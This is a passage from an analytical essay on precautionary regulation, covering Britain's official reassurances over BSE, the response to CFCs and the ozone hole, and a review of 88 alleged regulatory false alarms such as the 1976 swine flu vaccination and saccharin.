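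In May 1990 the government's Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC) told policymakers that "it would not be justified to state categorically that there was no risk". On 7 June the agriculture minister, John Gummer, told Parliament that British beef was "perfectly safe" and that the scientific evidence for this was clear. He also fed his daughter a burger, an image that Prospect's *John Gummer feeding his daughter a burger became the iconic image* treats as the symbol of the scandal.

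More often, the government said there was "no evidence" that people could catch BSE. This was literally true for several years, but researchers had not yet done, or in some cases started, the studies that could have produced the evidence:

| Question | Why it mattered | When work began |
|---|---|---|
| Can a cow pass BSE to her calf? | The 1989 ban on certain offal exempted calves under six months old | 1989 |
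| Do cattle get BSE from feed infected with scrapie? | The official case for safety assumed that BSE was scrapie | 1996 |
| What kind of processing destroys the agent? | The government had dropped the proposed standards in 1979 | After 1996 |
| How many cattle have BSE without symptoms? | Such animals were entering the food supply unnoticed | 1999, and only in cattle already barred from food |

Research on the first question eventually showed that cows could infect their calves. On the last question, the European Environment Agency noted in 2001 that nobody had ever surveyed the infected cattle without symptoms that were entering the food chain. Van Zwanenberg and Millstone say that the laboratories had the capacity for a survey and that it would have been fairly cheap. Once the disease became notifiable, MAFF owned every infected brain, and it was very reluctant to share them with senior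 American scientists.

The European Environment Agency calls the official reassurance about mad cow disease a classic case of mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm". The 1906 inquiry made the same mistake when it left asbestos off its list of causes of disease without anyone having examined the workers. In both cases, as with the missing animal tests on benzene, the lack of evidence meant little because nobody had done the studies.

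Long latency makes this mistake easier. Suppose an official in 1990 thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that BSE can infect people. If it can, the illness would probably take many years to appear, so the chance of seeing no human cases yet is perhaps 98 per cent. If it can't, there will be no cases. Seeing none should therefore lower the official's estimate only to about 9.8 per cent. A survey of slaughterhouses or a feeding experiment could have changed the estimate much more and much sooner.

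### How reassurance got in the way of precautions

Once ministers had said that beef was completely safe, any new safety measure, even one that cost almost nothing, suggested that it hadn't been.

In September 1989, people at a MAFF meeting recognised that mechanically recovered meat, the scraps that machines strip from bones, might contain infectious nerve tissue. According to the minutes, discussing this would show how illogical the planned controls were, and those present "agreed not to raise it". In February 1990 the Institute of Environmental Health Officers, whose members enforced the rules in slaughterhouses, suggested cutting the meat off cattle heads before splitting the skull to remove the brain. Agriculture ministers were uneasy about the existing practice, but civil servants persuaded them to keep it because new rules would lead to demands for action on spinal cords, nerves and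 lymph nodes.

Official reassurance also weakened the controls that did exist. In November 1989 the government banned brains and certain other cattle offal from human food. MAFF insisted that the ban wasn't scientifically necessary, so slaughterhouse staff had little reason to follow it carefully. Unannounced inspections in 1995 found 48 per cent of slaughterhouses breaking the rules. A representative of the enforcement staff said they had received the message that the ban was perhaps "a bit of window dressing".

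Van Zwanenberg and Millstone argue that if MAFF had admitted from the start that there was some risk, it could have presented each measure as an improvement and said openly that eliminating the remaining risk would cost too much. This seems right to me as an account of the incentives. It's harder to know how consumers would have reacted to a government that said beef was probably, but not certainly, safe.

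### Advisers who left out a measure

In 1988, Southwood's committee did not recommend banning the brains of all cattle from food, although cattle with no symptoms could also be infectious. Southwood explained in March 1996 that "we felt it was a no-goer", because MAFF already considered the committee's proposals revolutionary. The European Environment Agency describes this as self-censorship. Southwood was speaking just after the crisis broke, and his account may make the committee look more far-sighted than it was. If his account is accurate, the public received the advisers' political judgement as a scientific one.

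When advisers leave out a measure because they expect ministers to refuse it, the harm to decisions is hard to see from outside. Ministers then say, truthfully, that they did everything the scientists recommended, and people conclude that the scientists saw no need for more. No one has to defend the omission because it doesn't look like a decision.

The ban on cattle offal came nine months after the committee reported. A government adviser had told officials in confidence that he had recommended such a ban to the pet food industry, which would have given pets better protection than people. Pet food companies and makers of meat products then told MAFF that they would remove the offal anyway, and ministers did not want them to act first. A 1996 estimate put the number of infected cattle eaten between mid-1988 and the end of 1989 at 30,000, counting only animals at least halfway through the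 incubation period.

Officials also edited SEAC's advice. In 1990 SEAC drafted a paper on beef safety, which said that no scientist could give an absolute guarantee. MAFF and the Department of Health suggested changes, and an official told ministers that "the most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" had gone. The editorial *The Phillips report on BSE and vCJD* (2000) accused the government of manipulating SEAC.

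### Where Phillips and the EEA authors differ

The Phillips inquiry took evidence from more than 600 witnesses and had to judge the government by what people knew at the time. It criticised the government's approach as one "whose object was sedation". According to The Telegraph, it also found that a statement by one Chief Medical Officer was likely to give false reassurance, and criticised his successor for saying in 1993 and 1995 that beef was safe without making sure that his statements reflected his own view of the risk.

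On motives, the BSE Inquiry's *Findings and Conclusions* (2000) are much kinder than the EEA chapter:

| | Phillips inquiry | Van Zwanenberg and Millstone |
|---|---|---|
| Did MAFF favour farmers over consumers? | No, this was not its policy | Yes, covertly |
| Why did ministers reassure the public? | They believed the risk was remote and feared an alarmist overreaction | They wanted to protect beef sales and limit public spending |
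| Were the safety measures adequate? | Sensible, but not always timely or properly enforced | Too little and too late |

Phillips and his colleagues also concluded that the government "did not lie". They thought the response was weak because many people did not really believe in the danger. "In their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen," they wrote, as quoted in The Independent's *Public misled over BSE*.

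Van Zwanenberg and Millstone find the inquiry's conclusions hard to reconcile with its own evidence. They have a good point about early 1988, since the minute recording MacGregor's refusal is explicitly about money and exports. But people can sincerely believe a conclusion that suits them, so the documents don't prove that ministers privately thought beef was dangerous. Gummer, too, may well have believed that beef was safe, but that is a poor defence of his 1990 statement. He claimed there was clear scientific evidence that beef was perfectly safe, a month after the government's advisers had warned against ruling out a risk.

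The two explanations suggest somewhat different remedies. If the main problem was a conflict of interest, the government should separate food safety from the promotion of farming, as it did by creating the Food Standards Agency. A rough comparison within Europe supports this, because countries such as Ireland, where one institution had both jobs, took fewer precautions than countries such as Austria, which split them. If the problem was misplaced confidence, a separate agency could make the same mistake, and publishing the advice and the uncertainty would matter more. Phillips recommended that advisers should not water down their assessment of a risk to avoid alarming the public. SEAC later did better when advising on beef on the bone, setting out the likely consequences of several options and leaving the choice to ministers.

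### How many people died

Van Zwanenberg and Millstone quote Collinge's view in 1999 that there might be no more than another 100 cases of vCJD, or as many as a million. By October 2000 Britain had 85 definite or probable cases, and 80 of those people had died.

The Genetic Literacy Project's *Nightmare germ* (2024) reports a total of over 200 deaths in the late 1990s, but the British count was 80 by October 2000, so the figure is probably a later worldwide total. It is a weak source for an exact number, but there is no sign of anything like a million deaths. The outcome was close to the bottom of the 1999 range.

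Scientists and senior government advisers had warned in writing by May 1988, when a meeting concluded that "BSE may be transmissible to humans", and they were right. The figure of a million was an upper limit under great uncertainty, so it would be unfair to call it a failed prediction. The low toll also doesn't show that precautions were unnecessary, because the controls of 1988 and 1989 presumably prevented some infections, though nobody can say how many. One case can't show whether warnings usually overstate the harm.

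The final toll does matter for judging the most expensive option, which was to slaughter almost every cow in Britain at a cost of £12–15 billion. Preventing all of the roughly 200 deaths this way would have cost at least £60 million per life, while preventing a million deaths would have cost at most about £15,000 per life. Rejecting the slaughter was reasonable, because officials in 1988 could not have known which toll was closer to the truth, and it would not have saved everyone, since many people had already eaten infected beef.

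Rejecting the cheap options was much less reasonable. Destroying the sick cattle would have cost about £1.5 million, and would have been worth it even if it saved only a few lives. By comparison, the government expected in 1998 to spend £4.2 billion on BSE between 1996 and 2001, mostly on compensation, and the export ban of March 1996 ended a trade worth £700 million a year. Earlier controls would not have avoided all of these costs, but much of the loss came from a collapse in confidence, which the government had made worse by promising more safety than its scientists could.

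## CFCs and the ozone layer: a faster response

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Chemists developed them in the 1920s to replace poisonous or flammable refrigerants, such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide. CFCs were neither, and companies were soon also using them in spray cans, insulating foam, air conditioning and industrial cleaning. In 1974 two chemists warned that CFCs could damage the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut CFC production.

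The record on ozone is mixed, although people often cite it as the case that went right because the response took 13 years, compared with the 39 between the mesothelioma findings and Britain's asbestos ban. A few countries restricted spray cans within about four years, but most did very little for more than a decade. The ozone loss that scientists reported in 1985 was also much larger than they had predicted, and in a different place.

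### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule instead of two. About 90 per cent of it is in the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that would otherwise damage crops and cause more skin cancer and cataracts. Sunlight constantly makes ozone by splitting ordinary oxygen molecules into single atoms, which then join other oxygen molecules.

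CFCs upset this balance in four steps:

1. Almost nothing breaks CFCs down near the ground, so they spread through the lower atmosphere and slowly drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there splits chlorine atoms off them.
3. A chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and leaves ordinary oxygen behind: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a single oxygen atom, and the chlorine comes free again: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

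Because the chlorine comes out unchanged, one atom can repeat the last two steps thousands of times.

Over Antarctica, chlorine also destroys ozone through a process that nobody had thought of in 1974. In the polar winter, clouds form in the very cold stratosphere, and reactions on the cloud particles convert fairly harmless chlorine compounds into forms that attack ozone when sunlight returns in spring. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed this in 1986, and research flights in 1987 provided strong evidence for it.

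CFCs also last a long time. *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues, 2021) lists the lifetimes and relative damage in the table below. The last column assumes that a constant proportion of the gas disappears each year.

| Chemical | Average lifetime in the atmosphere | Damage to ozone per kilogram (CFC-11 = 1) | Share left 40 years after release |
|---|---|---|---|
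| CFC-11 | 52 years | 1 | 46% |
| CFC-12 | 102 years | 0.86 | 68% |
| HCFC-22, a substitute | 12 years | 0.03 | 3% |

### From the warning to the treaty

Officials had already heard that human activity might thin the ozone layer. In the early 1970s, Paul Crutzen and others warned about nitrogen compounds, and the US Department of Transportation funded a research programme. According to *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021), by the environmental policy institute IGSD, the programme reported in 1974 that the effects might be serious and recommended further investigation.

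In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published their paper on CFCs in *Nature*, but it got little immediate reaction. Later that year, at a meeting of the American Chemical Society, they called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray. Consumers began boycotts, and Canada, the United States and a few Nordic countries phased out CFCs as aerosol propellants. Cosmetic and convenience sprays made up about 58 per cent of CFC sales in 1976, and by 1978 North America had eliminated CFC sprays except for essential uses such as medicines.

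Some scientists were unimpressed by the theory that CFCs deplete ozone. A Professor Scorer wrote in *New Scientist* in 1975 that the only thing to have accumulated so far was "a number of theories", which the European Environment Agency later classed as an unsubstantiated assertion of safety. In the quoted words, he complains only about missing data, and the theory itself predicted that a noticeable loss would take decades to appear. In 1976 Russell Peterson, an adviser to President Ford who had worked for the chemical company DuPont for 26 years, called for immediate regulation, saying that "Chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty."

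Most other countries did not adopt similar aerosol bans, and over the next decade new and growing uses of CFCs offset the reductions. In March 1985 governments agreed the Vienna Convention, which created a framework for later controls. Two months later Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported the ozone hole. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987.

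### How scientists found the ozone hole

In 2001, the European Environment Agency described the discovery as essentially an accidental by-product of work done for other purposes. It added that a satellite programme had detected the ozone loss earlier, but that people had set the results aside because they seemed suspect. Both statements are partly true.

The British team was measuring ozone deliberately, but not to look for damage from CFCs. Shanklin joined the Survey after answering a 1977 advertisement for a physicist, and one of his main tasks was to check and correct the Antarctic ozone readings, according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*. In October 1983 the reading at the Halley station fell below 200 Dobson units for the first time, about half the level of the 1960s. (A hundred units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground-level pressure.)

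NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), Bhartia and McPeters, who both worked on the data, write that NASA's software compared each signal with 21 standard ozone profiles, ranging from 200 to 650 Dobson units, and flagged values far outside that range as unreliable. Processing was about nine months behind, so the team didn't see the October 1983 data until June 1984, when it noticed the flagged readings within hours. In popular accounts, the software instead threw away the low Antarctic values, and NASA found them only after reading the British paper.

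The team ruled out a faulty satellite and compared its readings with those from the American station at the South Pole. The station's readings were about twice as high and showed normal ozone, but they were wrong because staff had read the wrong channels on the instrument. New South Pole data in October 1984 agreed with the satellite. In December the team submitted a summary for a conference the following August, and the British paper came out in between.

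Farman remembered things differently. He told the British Library's oral history project that NASA had been flagging perhaps 70 per cent of its October data with nobody looking at it. The NASA scientists have an obvious interest in their own version, and Gavin Schmidt works for NASA too, but in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* Schmidt (2017) posted a copy of the conference summary, which is better evidence than anyone's memory. If the dates are right, the team doubted the satellite results for about four months, with good reason.

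Poor communication probably did more harm. In October 1983 Shanklin wrote to a NASA centre asking whether satellites could confirm his low readings, but a different centre ran the satellite instruments, and there is no record that the question reached it. The British readings weren't in the international data books that NASA used for checking. Shigeru Chubachi had also seen unusually low ozone at Japan's Syowa station in 1982, but few people noticed when he reported it at a conference in 1984. This was institutional ignorance again, although the scientists would have been glad to share the information. But Schmidt thinks that another group would soon have reported the hole if Farman's hadn't, so poor communication accounts for only a small part of the thirteen years.

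A bigger problem was that scientists' models had led them to expect a loss of about 1 per cent per decade in total ozone, with the first signs near 40 kilometres up. Satellites had also recorded values around 200 Dobson units over Antarctica as early as 1970, so one low reading meant little. The British paper was convincing because it had a long record from one place, which showed a steep fall. A monitoring programme designed only to test the 1974 prediction would have concentrated on small changes at high altitude and might well have missed the hole. This is a strong argument for general monitoring, which can detect harms that nobody has thought to look for.

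### What action in 1975 would have changed

Willi and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the world had started replacing CFCs in 1975, at about the pace it later managed under the treaty.

| | Result of starting in 1975 |
|---|---|
| Peak level of ozone-destroying chemicals outside the poles | About 20% lower |
| Peak level over the poles | About 30% lower |
| Antarctic ozone hole | Still forms, but smaller and shallower |
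| Recovery outside the poles | About 20 years earlier |
| Recovery of the ozone hole | About 25 years earlier |

The ozone hole would have formed even without the delay, because so much CFC was already in the air and in equipment when the warning came. But the delay made the damage more severe and longer-lasting. It also added greenhouse gases equivalent to 85 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 1975 and 2000, or about 16 per cent of all carbon dioxide emissions in those years.

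The assumptions are rather favorable to early action. For example, the scenario ends all use of the solvent CFC-113 in 1975, but the cleaning fluid the paper mentions as a replacement appeared only in 1988 and could replace only half of the CFC-113. Research started in 1975 might have found the fluid sooner, but not in the same year. On the other hand, the scenario leaves out HFC-134a, a refrigerant that chemists had already developed and tested in the 1970s. Even if the benefits were only half as large, the ozone hole would recover more than a decade earlier.

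Willi and colleagues don't call the actual response unreasonable. In 1974 scientists disagreed about the theory, expected no noticeable ozone losses until the middle of the 21st century, and had no credible estimate of what replacing CFCs would cost.

### Five explanations for the speed

People usually attribute the fast response to a known mechanism, a small number of producers, available substitutes, a visible sign of harm, and a treaty that governments could tighten. Substitutes seem to explain the early bans best, and the adjustable treaty explains much of what happened after 1987. The other three probably helped, but the evidence for them is weaker.

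Before anyone had observed a loss of ozone, Molina and Rowland explained how CFCs would destroy it. This allowed several governments to act without waiting for victims, which did not happen with asbestos or benzene. But the same explanation was available to every government, and most ignored it. The explanation also left out the polar clouds, which led scientists to underestimate the danger.

A small number of large chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few firms to deal with. Having few producers can't be enough by itself to bring a fast response, because Monsanto was the American producer of PCBs and resisted ending production. The small number of countries involved may have mattered more. Developing countries accounted for less than 5 per cent of CFC use in the mid-1970s and made very little, so an agreement among industrial countries could cover nearly all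 production and use.

**Available substitutes.** The early bans covered the uses that were easiest to replace, which the earlier rule for closing a suspect pump helps to explain. Suppose that replacing every CFC would cost 100 units and prevent 100 units of harm if the theory is right. Under that rule, governments should act if they think the theory is at least 50 per cent likely. If replacing the CFCs in spray cans costs 5 units and prevents 58 units of harm, the threshold falls to about 8 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show how a government could reasonably ban CFCs in hair spray and still allow them in refrigerators on the same evidence.

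For other uses, the treaty seems to have encouraged substitutes as much as substitutes made the treaty possible. HFC-134a went into commercial production only after 1987. In 1988 the American food packaging industry agreed to phase out CFC-12 within a year, partly by using HCFC-22, which manufacturers were already making before the 1974 warning. Companies had little reason to switch while CFCs were cheap and legal, so officials who ask about substitutes before regulating may get too pessimistic an answer.

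Sources disagree about whether the ozone hole prompted governments to act. Brooks (2012), in *Sherwood Rowland*, argues that it takes a disaster to spur action, and the European Environment Agency (2003) wrote that the hole's discovery triggered the international measures. Bhartia and McPeters say that the hole arguably had no direct influence on the signing of the Montreal Protocol in 1987, though it greatly helped the public and policymakers accept the phase-out. The order of events doesn't settle the matter. North America had restricted aerosols seven years before anyone reported the hole, and the Vienna Convention came two months before the report. But the convention was only a framework, and every binding international limit came after the hole was reported. The cause was still in dispute in late 1985, when changes in air circulation and the solar cycle were credible alternatives to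 chlorine, so if the hole did persuade governments, it did so before scientists had fully explained it.

The 1987 treaty required cuts in CFCs but not a full phase-out. European ministers accepted the need for a phase-out in March 1989, and in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to complete one by 2000. Later changes covered more chemicals and set earlier deadlines. Because the treaty could be tightened later, governments could agree to the first step without settling how bad the problem was or what every industry would use instead. However, a compromise reached this way can last too long. The European Environment Agency thought that regulators had perhaps been too tolerant of the first substitutes, which also damage ozone, because they compared well with CFCs.

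Farman wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone* that an end to the ozone problem seemed to be in sight "by good fortune rather than good judgement". He had a point, because if Antarctic ozone had declined only as slowly as the models predicted, governments would have had much less evidence that anything was wrong when deciding whether to tighten the treaty.

### Estimated benefits

The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that full compliance with the treaty would prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer, about 1.6 million skin cancer deaths and more than 45 million cataracts in the United States. It valued the health benefits between 1990 and 2165 at about $4.2 trillion. The European Environment Agency uses the UN Environment Programme's 2009 figures of 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts avoided. Its 2013 volume added a climate benefit of 215 billion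 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent over two decades, worth €2,150 billion at €10 a tonne.

The American estimate of skin cancers, which covers only one country, is 14 times the UN figure, while its estimate of cataracts is about a third of the UN's. The totals clearly depend heavily on the period and the method, so it would be a mistake to rely on any one of them. Such studies also tend to compare the treaty with a world in which CFC use keeps growing. Governments would probably have acted once the hole appeared, even without the 1987 agreement, so the benefit of acting then rather than a few years later is smaller than these comparisons suggest. Still, the benefits are probably far larger than the costs. Willi and colleagues say that few consumers noticed the change.

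### Recovery and the need to keep measuring

According to the latest completed UN assessment, from 2022, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* repeats these dates and reports that ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since around 2000, relative to the levels before the hole. The full 2026 assessment is due at the end of the year, according to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion*.

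The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence about its recovery. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that NASA and NOAA scientists attribute the difference partly to an unusually large polar vortex, the ring of winds that traps cold air over Antarctica. They estimate that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had remained at their 2000 levels, and they still expect recovery by the 2070s.

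The treaty also exempted ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators thought that only about 0.5 per cent would escape and that this use would decline. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), a study in *Nature Communications* found that the use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent escapes. At current rates this could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. Without the delay, the study's recovery date would be about 2066, much later than the UN's 2040, presumably because the study measures recovery differently. Regulators made a similar assumption about PCBs in closed equipment, but this time the treaty's members can still change the rule.

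They can correct such mistakes only if somebody is measuring. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reported a September 2026 warning from the World Meteorological Organization that the ability to track long-term recovery was disappearing. The Halley record ran for decades before it showed anything alarming, and a government looking for savings in the 1970s could easily have decided it was no longer needed.

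## False alarms: what a review of 88 claimed cases found

Asbestos, benzene, PCBs, BSE and CFCs all turned out to be dangerous, so these cases can't be used to estimate how often warnings are wrong. Critics of the precautionary principle say that acting on weak evidence leads governments to restrict many harmless things. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner tested this claim in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007). They collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation, and only four met their definition of a regulatory false positive.

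Hansen and Tickner retold the study in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the EEA's 2013 volume, and concluded that fear of false positives should not stop governments from taking justified precautions. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that the critics had collected few good examples of false alarms.

### How the researchers sorted the cases

Hansen and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. Most of the cases came from a handful of books. *Facts versus Fears*, Lieberman and Kwon's 1998 list of "the greatest unfounded health scares of recent times" for the American Council on Science and Health, was a source for 28 of the 88. Hansen and Tickner accepted two of those 28, saccharin and food irradiation, as false positives.

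A case had to meet two conditions to count as a regulatory false positive:

1. Regulators suspected that an activity posed a risk and took measures to reduce it.
2. Later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk.

"High confidence" means at least 67 per cent, on a scale the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had used. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted as measures, but decisions to do more research did not, nor did a company's decision to withdraw a product because it feared lawsuits.

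To judge each risk, the researchers looked first at reports by international expert panels, then at national bodies, and then at journal articles. If the experts disagreed, they usually rejected the claim that the case was a false positive. The chapter lists every case, and the totals are:

| Category | Meaning | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The jury is still out" | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
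| Real risk | There is evidence of a hazard and of exposure to it | 28 | Acid rain |
| Unregulated alarm | Somebody raised an alarm, but no government acted on it | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Risk-risk trade-off | Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Regulatory false positive | The case meets both conditions | 4 | Saccharin |

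The "real risk" category includes PCBs and the destruction of the ozone layer, which critics had also listed as needless scares. Surprisingly, BSE is under "the jury is still out", although it had already killed people. The dispute was presumably about how many more would die.

Critics had written that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests. In 1996 a US government research programme found that most forests were not known to be suffering, but that acid rain had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests in the east. Hansen and Tickner correctly count this as a real risk, although the critics were right about most forests. Their review asked only whether a risk existed, so it can't identify cases where a small risk was heavily regulated, which critics of the precautionary principle also complain about.

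The nitrite case favours the regulators more clearly. Nitrites protect cured meat from botulism, a rare but often fatal form of food poisoning, but they can also form carcinogens in the body. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture made bacon producers use less nitrite and add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the reaction. Within a year of monitoring starting, nearly all bacon was free of measurable carcinogens of this type. Producers removed most of the cancer risk while keeping the protection against botulism, although critics called the concern an unfounded scare.

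The health effects of mobile phones were still disputed in 2013. Most expert reviews had concluded that using one for less than ten years is probably harmless. But many chronic diseases take longer than that to appear, and a few small studies had found slightly more brain tumours of certain types among long-term users. Even if research shows that phones are harmless, they will count as a regulatory false positive only where a government restricted them. Many of the reviews had advised only caution and further research.

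### The 1976 swine flu vaccination

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new strain of flu similar to the one that killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Blood tests indicated that the virus had spread from person to person among more than 200 recruits, according to *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). Sencer directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), the federal agency that proposed the vaccination programme, so the article is partly a defence of his own decision.

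Three popular theories made the outbreak look like the start of a pandemic. The first was that major epidemics came every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968, though on that pattern the next one was due in 1979, not 1977. The second was that the most dangerous strains returned after 60 or 70 years. The third was that a new strain had never appeared without causing a major epidemic.

On 10 March the CDC's advisory committee on vaccines recommended vaccinating the population. One member wanted to make the vaccine but store it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic, but Sencer and others thought distributing it would then take too long. In 1957, doctors had given only about a quarter of the available doses before the main outbreaks began. Manufacturers also had to decide quickly, because they grew the vaccine in fertilised eggs and were about to slaughter the roosters, as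 they did at the end of every season.

Sencer argued in a memo that the government could "tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". On 24 March President Gerald Ford consulted a group of leading scientists, who unanimously supported vaccination, and then asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate everyone in the country. Several of the scientists later said Ford seemed to have made up his mind before the meeting.

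Two small studies, one of human volunteers and one of monkeys in the United States, suggested that the virus was fairly mild. In the first, British researchers gave it to six volunteers, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. The programme's scientists knew about the British results but went ahead. Six healthy volunteers are too few to rule out a disease that kills one patient in a thousand, so the results were reason to reconsider the plan but not to abandon it.

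The vaccine's manufacturers then refused to release it unless the government agreed to cover claims for side effects. Sencer and Millar think this convinced the public that something was wrong with the vaccine. After vaccination began in October, doctors reported that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare condition that damages the nerves and can cause paralysis. Officials suspended the programme on 16 December. By then, more than 40 million Americans had received the vaccine. Swine flu did not return anywhere in the world that winter.

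Sources give different figures for the harm, but most of them fit together. Hansen and Tickner report 107 cases and six deaths, which is the count in mid-December 1976. Salmon (2017), in *Demand side interventions to increase and sustain vaccination uptake*, gives 500 reported cases and 25 deaths. *Risk of Guillain-Barré syndrome after 2010–2011 influenza vaccination* and *Vaccine Hesitancy* both give about ten extra cases per million vaccinations, or about 450 for 45 million people. That fits Salmon's total, since some of the 500 would have fallen ill without the vaccine.

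The federal government spent more than $100 million on the programme, and state and local agencies spent about $24 million. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. The government paid $83 million to people who claimed that the vaccine had injured them, and administrative and legal costs probably brought its spending on the lawsuits to about $100 million. The programme and the lawsuits together therefore cost around $225 million.

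Other damage is harder to price. The new health secretary dismissed Sencer and commissioned a report, *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), which described how public health authorities progressively lost credibility. But the government gained a national system for monitoring disease, and researchers learned much more about Guillain-Barré syndrome.

### Saccharin, irradiated food and corn blight

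In 1977 the United States required a warning label on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism seems to be specific to rats. Most now agree that saccharin does not cause bladder cancer in people, although a few disagree, and the government has dropped the label. Hansen and Tickner argue that nobody in 1977 could have known that the rat results would not apply to people. This seems right, and a label was a modest response to uncertain evidence, because people could still buy saccharin. In the benzene dispute, by contrast, there was strong evidence of cancer in people but none yet in animals.

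Food irradiation exposes food to gamma rays, X-rays or electron beams to kill insects and bacteria. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for potatoes, wheat and canned bacon in 1963. It withdrew the approval for bacon in 1968, after a review found that animals fed irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. In 1981 the World Health Organization concluded that irradiated food was safe at the doses it had examined. The FDA then reviewed more than 400 animal studies and found only five good enough to support a conclusion of safety on their own. It allowed irradiation of spices in 1983 and later of fruit, vegetables, meat and eggs.

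Hansen and Tickner count the FDA's reluctance to approve food irradiation as a false positive because they judge the process safe for people who eat the food. They had no similar evidence about the risk to workers who operate the equipment. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that irradiating 10 per cent of poultry could save the country up to $50 million a year.

Hansen and Tickner play down this loss because better hygiene could also have prevented food poisoning. They add that existing rules should already guarantee safe food, so irradiation would bring the public no immediate benefit. This argument is weak because people were getting food poisoning despite the rules. The EEA's first volume had also rejected the same reasoning when the asbestos industry said that careful handling would protect workers. It is reasonable to compare a technology with its alternatives, but only as people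 actually use those alternatives.

Southern corn leaf blight severely damaged the American maize harvest in 1970. The US Department of Agriculture expected the same in 1971 and decided that the country should plant more maize to compensate. The disease returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather was different. Little has been written about this case, so its costs are unclear.

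Only the saccharin and irradiation cases resemble the false alarm that critics of the precautionary principle usually have in mind, in which a government restricts a product that later proves safe. The other two cases were forecasts of natural outbreaks, and governments responded by increasing an activity rather than restricting one. Mass vaccination was a new activity on a huge scale, and it had a side effect that nobody had predicted. In 1976, someone could have used the precautionary principle to argue for or against vaccinating.

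Hansen and Tickner also suggest that false positives do less lasting damage than false negatives, because governments can quickly correct them. That was true of swine flu, where the mistake was clear within a year. But the FDA took about 15 years to approve any more uses of irradiation after withdrawing its approval for bacon. A government can usually reverse a mistaken restriction faster than it can remove PCBs from the sea, but only if somebody keeps studying the product and officials are willing to change their minds.

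### Cox's objection

In *Regulatory False Positives*, published in the same journal as the review, Louis Anthony Cox (2007) wrote that testing the precautionary principle against real cases was an excellent idea, but that the researchers had labelled many very uncertain risks as "real". By his account, they treated a risk as real because nobody had found a safe level of exposure, or because regulators had made deliberately cautious assumptions. They also treated statistical associations as known causes. By these criteria, even a non-existent risk could count as real, so the researchers might have missed false positives.

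The 1998 water scare in Sydney seems to support Cox. Laboratories reported large numbers of a parasite in water supplied to three million people, and officials told residents to boil it. Health surveys found no consistent increase in illness, and experts have disagreed about whether the parasites were there. The review lists the case as a real risk. It puts monosodium glutamate, a flavour enhancer, in the same category as dioxin and radon.

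However, a case moved out of "real risk" would go into "the jury is still out" unless there was strong evidence of safety. Cox's objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that 28 of the cases were real risks, but a weaker reason to think that many more than four should count as confirmed false positives.

Hansen and Tickner replied in a chapter published the same year, 2013. They accepted that other people might classify the cases somewhat differently, and said they had tried to make their method transparent enough for others to repeat. They remained confident that there are few genuine false positives. Greiner (2023), in *Regulatorisch falsch positive Entscheidungen*, a presentation from Germany's federal risk assessment institute, repeated the objection that the true rate of false positives could be much higher.

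### What 4 out of 88 measures

About 5 per cent of the alleged false positives in the review passed a strict test. If all 32 undecided cases turned out to be needless regulation, the share would be 41 per cent. Neither figure is the share of precautionary regulations that prove unnecessary. Measuring that would require starting with a list of regulations, including those no critic has complained about.

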